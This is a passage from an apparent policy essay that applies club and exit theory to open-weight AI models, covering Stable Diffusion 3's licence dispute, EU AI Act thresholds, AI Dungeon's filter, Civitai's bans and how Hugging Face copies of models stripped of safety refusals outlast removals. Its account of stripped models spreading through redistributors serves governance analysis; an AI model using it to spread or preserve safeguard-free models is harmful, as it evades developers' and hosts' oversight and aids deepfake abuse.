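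Laufer and colleagues found that most licence changes run from restrictive licences to permissive ones. This direction looks more deliberate, and they attribute it to a preference for openness. But carelessness could also produce it, if people who pay little attention to licences usually enter Apache 2.0 because it is familiar. About 30% of the altered models in the study had descriptions whose wording suggests software wrote them, so many makers were evidently not choosing every detail themselves.

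A better test would take one Gemma or Llama model and compare versions that had the safety restrictions removed with versions modified for other purposes. If the people who removed the safety restrictions replaced the licence more often, that would suggest they objected to its terms. No one appears to have published this comparison.

### A rule that people can ignore

In the example of the club of five, each member either accepted a restriction or paid to escape it. A licence offers a third choice, which is to stay and ignore the rule. The cost of ignoring it is roughly

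chance of getting caught × loss if caught

Suppose that the burdens of the rule are again 12, 9, 7, 3 and 0, and that each member who ignores it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a penalty of 50. The expected penalty is 0.05, which is less than the burden of obeying for A, B, C and D, so all four ignore the rule. E has no reason to care, and nobody leaves. The four who ignore the rule also have little reason to complain, because a complaint takes effort and draws attention to them. The rule could stay in the licence for years with hardly anyone obeying it.

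Now suppose A is a business with a 1 in 5 chance of a penalty of 100 if it ignores the rule. Ignoring the rule would cost A 20 on average, while obeying it costs 12. A would switch to a model with looser terms if switching cost 5. A is also the only member with much reason to argue about the licence.

A licence that hobbyists can safely ignore may still affect them if they rely on a business that has to comply with it. For example, if A runs the website where the others share their work and A moves to another model, the others may follow to stay with A, even though the rule itself never bothered them.

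Licence disputes should therefore come mainly from businesses and concern terms that affect their income or property. Hobbyists should object more to requirements they can't easily ignore, such as the form Llama 3's users had to fill in before downloading it. Most models should produce no visible dispute, because few have a community that could argue about a licence. Choksi and colleagues found that only 8.5% of the models in their data had any discussion or proposed changes on Hugging Face.

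### The dispute over Stable Diffusion 3

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024 under stricter terms than its earlier models. The model was free for non-commercial research. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024), a company could buy a "Creator" licence from $20 a month if it had less than $1 million in revenue, less than $1 million in investment and fewer than a million monthly users. Larger businesses needed an Enterprise licence.

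Users immediately complained that the model drew mangled hands and bodies. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* reports that some blamed Stability AI for filtering sexual images out of the training data, as it had for version 2.0. The company had described such a filter in a research paper, but it is not clear that the filter caused the problem.

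The objections to the licence came from businesses. On 17 June, Civitai suspended every Stable Diffusion 3 model on its site, along with any model trained on images that Stable Diffusion 3 had produced. Its chief executive, Justin Maier, thought the licence gave Stability AI too much power over these models. Stability AI's future was uncertain, and he feared that a new owner might demand large fees or force people to take their models down. Kent Keirsey, who runs the image company Invoke, objected that people who fine-tuned the model would not own the result.

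Civitai described its ban on Stable Diffusion 3 models as temporary and stayed in contact with Stability AI, so the ban was closer to a boycott than a departure. Hirschman placed boycotts on the border between exit and voice because participants stop buying but promise to return if the firm changes. The ban also affected users who could have ignored the licence at home, since they could no longer share those models on Civitai.

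Civitai, Invoke and the creator of ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models, then announced the Open Model Initiative to promote openly licensed models. The initiative seemed to be mostly a Discord server at that point, so it was not yet much of a threat to Stability AI. The company had more reason to worry that people would keep using its older models, which hobbyists had already improved a great deal.

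Stability AI (2024) dated its revised licence 5 July, 18 days after Civitai's suspension. Individuals and businesses with annual revenue of up to $1 million could now use the model commercially for free. In *License Update*, the company said, "We fixed the License", and promised not to limit the number of images people could make. It also promised never to ask people to delete their images or fine-tuned models unless they had broken the law or clearly violated its terms.

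#### Did the threat of exit cause the revision?

The content of the revision is better evidence than its timing. Stability AI could have addressed complaints about mangled bodies by promising a better model, which it did, without changing the licence. But it also promised not to make people delete their models, a requirement close to what Maier had feared, and acknowledged that the licence had caused "confusion and concern in the community".

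But Stability AI had other reasons to change the licence. Its new investors and new chief executive may have wanted different terms anyway. The concession also cost little, since even 1,000 small subscribers paying $20 a month would have brought in only $240,000 a year. Larger companies still had to pay, and the acceptable use policy stayed in place.

Civitai's suspension probably helped bring about the revision, but the complaints and the suspension came at the same time, so the case can't show whether complaints alone would have been enough. It fits the prediction that rule-makers soften a rule when members can leave and they have something to lose. Stability AI needed businesses to build on its models, and Civitai could keep a new model from reaching much of its audience.

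A later dispute over banned uses went differently. Stability AI's acceptable use policy prohibited sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the site looked for solutions until the deadline but then had to withdraw Stability AI's core models from its own image generator to comply. Because Civitai offered the models openly as a service, it couldn't ignore the rule as easily as someone running a downloaded copy at home, who had little chance of getting caught.

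### What the law adds to the cost of a fork

A developer might never notice that someone has breached its licence, but the law can also place duties on people who modify models. The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of forks would face a substantial new burden if they counted as providers.

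Most people who modify a general-purpose AI model don't become providers themselves. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they do so only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how it interprets providers' obligations.

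Jack Morris trained a version of gpt-oss in four days, but he would have needed about a year on the same chips to reach that threshold.

If someone altering a model doesn't know how much computing the original took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ calculations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original poses a "systemic risk". The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same figures. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so altering a model with 8 billion parameters would reach the lower threshold after about 700 billion tokens. *Deep Ignorance* used less than a 2,000th as much text when trying to restore omitted knowledge, so even a fork made for that purpose would usually fall well below the threshold.

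Even a maker who crossed the threshold would have to document only the changes to the model and the new training data. These rules therefore make leaving almost no harder for the maker of a typical stripped version.

Removing refusals takes so little computing that the amount used is a poor measure of how much a stripped version changes the risk. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, the underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which regulators assess case by case. The maker of a stripped version therefore can't be certain of avoiding a provider's duties, even if the modification takes little computing.

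The Act may also encourage some developers to loosen their licences. Providers of models without systemic risk can avoid several duties if they use a free and open-source licence that allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model. A licence with a revenue limit like Stability AI's, or a limit on users like Meta's, might not qualify. If developers dropped such limits to gain the exemption, the change could be mistaken for a response to forks.

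#### Changes in 2026

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. This makes it riskier for a provider to ignore the rules, but doesn't make more modifiers count as providers. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the year's changes, mentions no change to the one-third threshold.

Businesses that build products on models stripped of their safety restrictions face a separate rule. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone who modifies an AI system (a product, not just a model) may become its provider if the change makes it high-risk. A company that adapted a general chatbot to rank job applicants might therefore become its provider, whether or not the underlying model still had its safety restrictions. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment until 2 December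 2027.

A new EU ban on "nudifier" systems is more relevant to image models stripped of their safety restrictions. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not put an AI system on the EU market if its purpose is to create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They also may not offer a system that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, and deployers may not use a system to make them.

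This ban has no computing threshold, so a system could break it even if removing the model's safeguards took almost no computing power. It is less clear how the ban applies to someone who only uploads altered weights, since weights alone are not a complete system. A service that runs an image model without its safeguards for customers in the EU is much more exposed to the ban, and regulators can find it more easily than a person using the same model at home.

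## Services and hosting sites that tightened their rules

Regulators, suppliers and payment companies can put pressure on a service, and the service can pass that pressure on to its users because it has something to withhold. A developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded, but a host can delete a model, hide it from search, stop its maker from earning money or close the maker's account. Hosts and online services are therefore much more like Buchanan's swimming club than open-weight developers are, and there is more reason to expect one departure to lead to others.

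### AI Dungeon and its supplier

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game made by Latitude. Players type what they want to do, and a language model continues the story. In 2020 Latitude began using GPT-3, a closed model that ran on OpenAI's computers. In a 2021 news report on the AI Incident Database, a veteran player called the jump in creativity and storytelling "heavenly". The game was attracting more than 20,000 players a day.

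In early 2021 Latitude learned that players were publishing stories about the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI, its only supplier of language models, banned such content. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude had very little time to choose between building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked other sexual content and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude built its own. Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content* reports that Latitude began testing the filter on 26 April without telling players, and that some players' stories stopped with the message "The AI doesn't know what to say".

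Much of the anger was about how Latitude enforced the ban. The filter flagged innocent stories, an automatic system banned some players by mistake, and people at Latitude read private stories to check them. Vice's *Text adventure game community in chaos over moderators reading their erotica* quotes a researcher's estimate that almost half of the players were involved with sexual stories, which they had expected to stay private. A player quoted in TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored* complained of privacy violations, called the filter "completely broken", and said the model was still producing the banned material, which Latitude later confirmed. Some players had lost their accounts over passages the model wrote. Members of the game's community found unsafe text in the data Latitude had used for fine-tuning, and Latitude then discovered that OpenAI's base model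 had the same problem.

Bad enforcement can therefore make a rule a burden on people who don't object to it. In the example of the club of five, the rule did not burden E. A filter that blocked E's stories by mistake, or let a stranger read them, would give E a reason to leave too.

### Starting again with a weaker model

Players who left AI Dungeon couldn't take GPT-3 with them. In June 2021, about seven weeks after the filter appeared, some of them launched NovelAI, a subscription service for writing fiction. They built it on open-weight models from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group. The larger of these, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest version of GPT-3. The founders had to fine-tune the models on fiction, write the software and pay for computers.

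A count of models stripped of their refusals would miss NovelAI, because it used EleutherAI's models, which had no refusals to remove. Yet NovelAI looks more like a secession than most of the stripped models on Hugging Face, since people left because of a restriction and built a replacement for what they had lost. Open weights made this possible, because a small group could not have trained a comparable model from scratch in seven weeks.

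Unlike a file on somebody's computer, a rival service can become more valuable to each user as others join. Suppose a service is worth 6 to each member of the club of five, plus 2 for every member who uses it, and a new rule reduces that value by 12, 9, 7, 3 and 0 for the five members, as before. A rival opens without the rule. It is worth only 3.5 to each user, plus 2 for every member who uses it, including that user.

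| Already at the rival | Next to decide | Payoff from staying | Payoff from moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | 4 | 5.5 |
| A | B | 5 | 7.5 |
| A and B | C | 5 | 9.5 |
| A, B and C | D | 7 | 11.5 |
| A, B, C and D | E | 8 | 13.5 |

All five move, including E, who never minded the rule and ends up worse off than before anyone left. If the rival were worth less than 2, A would stay and so would everyone else. A modest improvement in the rival can therefore cause everyone to leave a service that would otherwise have lost no one.

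AI Dungeon did not empty in this way and was still running in 2023. Many players who objected moved to NovelAI or to programs they could run themselves, but there seem to be no published figures on how many left or in what order. One reason the game lasted may be that its players depended little on each other. Stories stayed private unless players shared them, so a player lost nothing in the game itself when a stranger stopped playing. Players could often exchange advice and story ideas on forums that Latitude didn't own.

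Latitude softened its enforcement that summer. In August 2021 it stopped reading players' unpublished stories. According to Techdirt, it also made a new arrangement with OpenAI under which Latitude's own models handled requests that triggered OpenAI's filter, so the game no longer stopped. This fits the prediction that rule-makers soften a restriction when members can leave, since players could move to NovelAI, which had opened two months earlier. But Latitude credits players' complaints and doesn't mention rivals. It kept the ban on sexual content involving children and changed the parts of its enforcement that had hurt other players, much as Stability AI did when it loosened the filter for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

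Latitude was also a dissatisfied member of a club, as one of OpenAI's customers. Later, when its players already had a choice of services, it changed its main AI provider and redesigned the game so that it no longer depended on a single one.

### Civitai's two rounds of rules

Civitai, a site for sharing image models and the pictures made with them, gave its users far more contact with one another than AI Dungeon did. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors in November 2024. Users could also pay one another for a particular model or image by offering a "bounty" in the site's currency, Buzz, which cost a dollar per 1,000. Others then competed to supply it. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025, and 84% of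 them had ended with an award. A maker who left Civitai would therefore lose customers as well as an audience.

Civitai in turn relied on card payment processors, and it announced new rules under pressure from them on 23 April 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site banned content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. Users could still post content showing real people, but they could no longer earn money from it, and Civitai made it harder to find.

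These concessions were not enough. In May, Civitai (2025) told users that its card processor would stop serving it on the 23rd. It offered annual memberships before then and said it would later accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers. The day before the cut-off, it announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove all models and images of real people, even innocent ones. It said this was required to continue talks with specialist payment companies. Maiberg (2025) reports in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that Civitai also partly blamed new AI regulations in the United States and Europe.

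Users have less power over a hosting site's rules when somebody else is putting pressure on the site. Suppose a site would lose 40% of its income if it could no longer take card payments, and 15% if it enforced an unpopular rule and users left. The site will enforce the rule even if it agrees with the users and believes their threats to leave. Those threats would work only if they mattered to the payment company, which has little to lose if Civitai's users go elsewhere.

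Moving to another commercial site might not have helped for long. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) reports that a rival, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic content and depictions of real celebrities in July 2025, and that it also blamed payment companies. When the same few companies can cut off every host that takes cards, users can't escape the rule by switching between those hosts. A free archive is less exposed because it has no card payments to lose.

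### Where the banned models went

404 Media reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Users had begun organising an archive earlier in May, and by July several hundred of them were still finding and re-uploading deleted models. The reporter traced more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, about a tenth of the number deleted. Others may have survived on people's own computers or on sites the reporter didn't check.

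The archivists saved copies of the models' weights on Hugging Face under uninformative names, so visitors couldn't find a model by searching for the person it depicted. The original makers lost the ratings, comments and any income they had on Civitai.

Most of the deleted models depicted women, usually celebrities, and people used such models to make sexual images of them without their consent. Club theory doesn't count this harm because the women were not members of the site. A full account of what Civitai's ban achieved would have to include the harm it prevented to these women.

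The April rules also led people to copy models. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that at least one of seven major sites restricts, counting versions and copies separately. Nearly half of the models dated April 2025 were copied from Civitai to a single archive site on 24 April, the day after Civitai announced its rules.

The people who made these models may not have taken part in what Wang and colleagues call a mass migration. Everything the researchers found on that archive, which publishes no rules about content, was a copy from another site. They traced 3,820 of its stored files to Hugging Face and found that only 424 accounts had uploaded them. A few people with suitable software could have copied thousands of models in a day without the makers' involvement.

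The makers' later behavior supports this reading. New models of the kinds studied fell only slightly on Civitai, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This suggests that makers whose work was still allowed kept publishing there. It doesn't mean that people ignored the ban, because the study includes models that Civitai allows but some other site restricts. The May figure is also too early to show much about the ban on real people, which Civitai announced near the end of that month.

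Many makers also publish the same model on several sites. Wang and colleagues found 2,093 models whose descriptions linked to the same model on another site, and 48% of those links led to Civitai. Some links may be older than the new rules, but they show how a maker can prepare to leave a site while still publishing there.

Some makers, however, object to copying. Four filled their models' descriptions with politically sensitive Chinese phrases unrelated to the models. They could then find unauthorised copies by searching for the phrases, which might also trigger censorship of copies on strictly moderated sites. The four makers would probably not have taken this trouble if they cared only about the weights. They evidently wanted people to visit their own pages, and they would lose that benefit if they left the hosting site.

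### How much activity Civitai kept

People on Civitai published fewer images that summer, but the decline was modest. One user's count, *Beyond the Peak* (2025), found 12% fewer images in the first four days of July than the average for the same days of the previous four months. The sample is very short and ends on an American public holiday. The decline also followed the loss of card payments, which made it harder to buy Buzz, the currency people spend to generate images on the site. Some of the decline may therefore be due to the payment problem rather than the rules.

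Civitai also remained active after the ban. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) lists new image search, profile and training features in November 2026, a year and a half later.

The rival-service example suggests why most people stayed. Members in that example had to choose one service or the other, whereas Civitai's users could keep their accounts and get a missing model from an archive. Suppose that using the archive lowers each of the five members' payoffs by 1. A now gets 15 by staying, compared with 5.5 from moving to the rival alone. B, C and D also get 15, E gets 16, and nobody leaves. An archive that looks like a competitor can thus help a host keep its members, because it removes most of the burden of the host's rules.

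The rules also left most of the site untouched. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 models and add-ons on Civitai and flagged 15% as designed to imitate real people. Someone who made fantasy landscapes or cartoon characters had little reason to leave. A ban on most of what people used the site for would be a much harder test of whether the presence of other users could keep them there.

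### What Hugging Face removes

Civitai's archivists depended on Hugging Face, which bans content designed for unauthorised access or malicious code. Its written rules also let it remove models, suspend accounts and require uploaders to reduce the risk of some kinds of misuse beforehand. Users can complain about a decision, as ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* explains.

Hugging Face has used this power sparingly. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that it did not screen models stripped of safety restrictions before publication and stepped in only when users reported them. In July 2025 journalists sent it links to models for making sexual deepfakes, and it removed some but not all of the models, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Because enforcement relies on complaints, Hugging Face can remove one maker's model and leave up another's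 similar model that nobody reported.

Hugging Face's October 2026 removal of a model marketed for offensive hacking followed no clearer pattern. Stokel-Walker reports that in July of that year the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their restrictions removed. After the October removal, the same maker still had several models with their restrictions removed on the site, including another version of the same base model whose name did not mention attacks. Hugging Face also left up models that other makers openly advertised for offensive use. So although advertised purpose might explain why it treated this maker's models differently, it doesn't explain the site's decisions overall.

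If a model's advertised purpose does decide whether it is allowed, the host's rule would have little effect on makers, like a licence term that people can safely ignore. Makers could publish the same weights with a blander description and keep their account and audience, so they wouldn't need to leave or argue.

Stricter enforcement could still matter. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing models without safeguards to everyone was different. Taking models down mainly hinders casual users, who wouldn't know where else to look.

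#### A new owner

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced on 3 September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. The site held 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies relied on it, according to *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* (Yildirim, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that developers could keep choosing their own models, software and chips.

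That promise concerns competition more than safety, and it doesn't cover whether versions stripped of their safety restrictions may stay. Nvidia has a commercial reason to be lenient, because it sells more chips when people run more models, regardless of what those models refuse. But it also has far more to lose than a small company if a government or a large customer objects.

Leaving Hugging Face would be harder than leaving most sites, even though the weights are free to copy, because users are in the habit of looking for models there. The consultancy noze points out in *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* that the site's address is also the default in the software people use to download models. Each user can easily change that setting, but a maker who moves elsewhere has to persuade every user to do so or lose those who don't.

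### Why copies outlast removals

When a host removes a stripped language model, other copies usually remain. 10a Labs found that redistributors had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 copies. The largest made 2,905 and took public requests on a page with about 3,000 discussions. Another of the three had a collection of more than 26,000 models, of which stripped models were a small part.

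The number of copies per original varies widely around the average. One maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people, or more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two, and some may have had none. A popular stripped model is therefore much harder to suppress than an obscure one.

Copies make a stripped model harder to remove. Suppose a host has a 90% chance of finding and deleting each stripped repository, independently of the others. A model with no copies has a 10% chance of surviving. With two copies, the chance that at least one of the three repositories survives is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. In practice, a host that finds the original could often find the copies too, because their descriptions usually name the model they came from. The copies that matter most are on other sites, where the host can't delete them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports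 that a third of the uncensored models it found on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms, many of which import models to make their own collections more attractive.

10a Labs cites the redistributor whose 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face as evidence that copies persist. The report doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account, or how many of the models became harder to get. The case shows that the supply continued after the loss of one big redistributor, but not how it would hold up if a host tried to end it.

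10a Labs argues that redistribution is the most concentrated stage of the supply, so action against a few redistributors would have more effect than action against the same number of makers. The figures support this in the short run, since without the three largest accounts there would have been just over one copy per original instead of 2.4. But repackaging takes less skill than removing restrictions and much of it is automatic, so somebody else could take over the work. The theory of best-shot goods suggests that somebody would, since a single willing account can serve everyone.

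### Did early departures draw others?

None of the three cases provides good evidence of a cascade. AI Dungeon comes closest, because its critics founded a rival and other players joined them. Those players may have been following one another or all reacting to the same filter. Dated posts from 2021 might show whether some players tolerated the filter until the people they wrote with left, but no one appears to have published a study of them.

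Most of the visible movement on Civitai was of files rather than users. A few hundred volunteers copied models, and a much larger number of people could then use the copies without giving up their Civitai accounts. Some of the 12% fall in published images could have come from users who left because others had, but the fall is small enough, and has enough other possible causes, that such a cascade isn't needed to explain it.

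AI Dungeon's players couldn't get GPT-3 anywhere else, so anyone who found the filter intolerable had to leave. Civitai's users could copy the weights, so they could escape the rule and stay on the site. When a host can exclude people but can't prevent copying, its rules are likely to lead to archives more often than to rival communities. Rival communities should appear when the host controls something users can't copy and the rule spoils most of what they came for.

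Hugging Face has not yet given its users that kind of reason to leave. If it banned every stripped version and enforced the ban, the largest redistributors could influence whether users regrouped elsewhere. Makers depend on them to reach people with ordinary computers, and users depend on them for working files. If those few accounts settled on the same new site, many others would have a reason to follow, even if Hugging Face had never removed any of their own files. If the redistributors scattered or gave up, the makers' original files might survive in dozens of places without a community forming around any of them.
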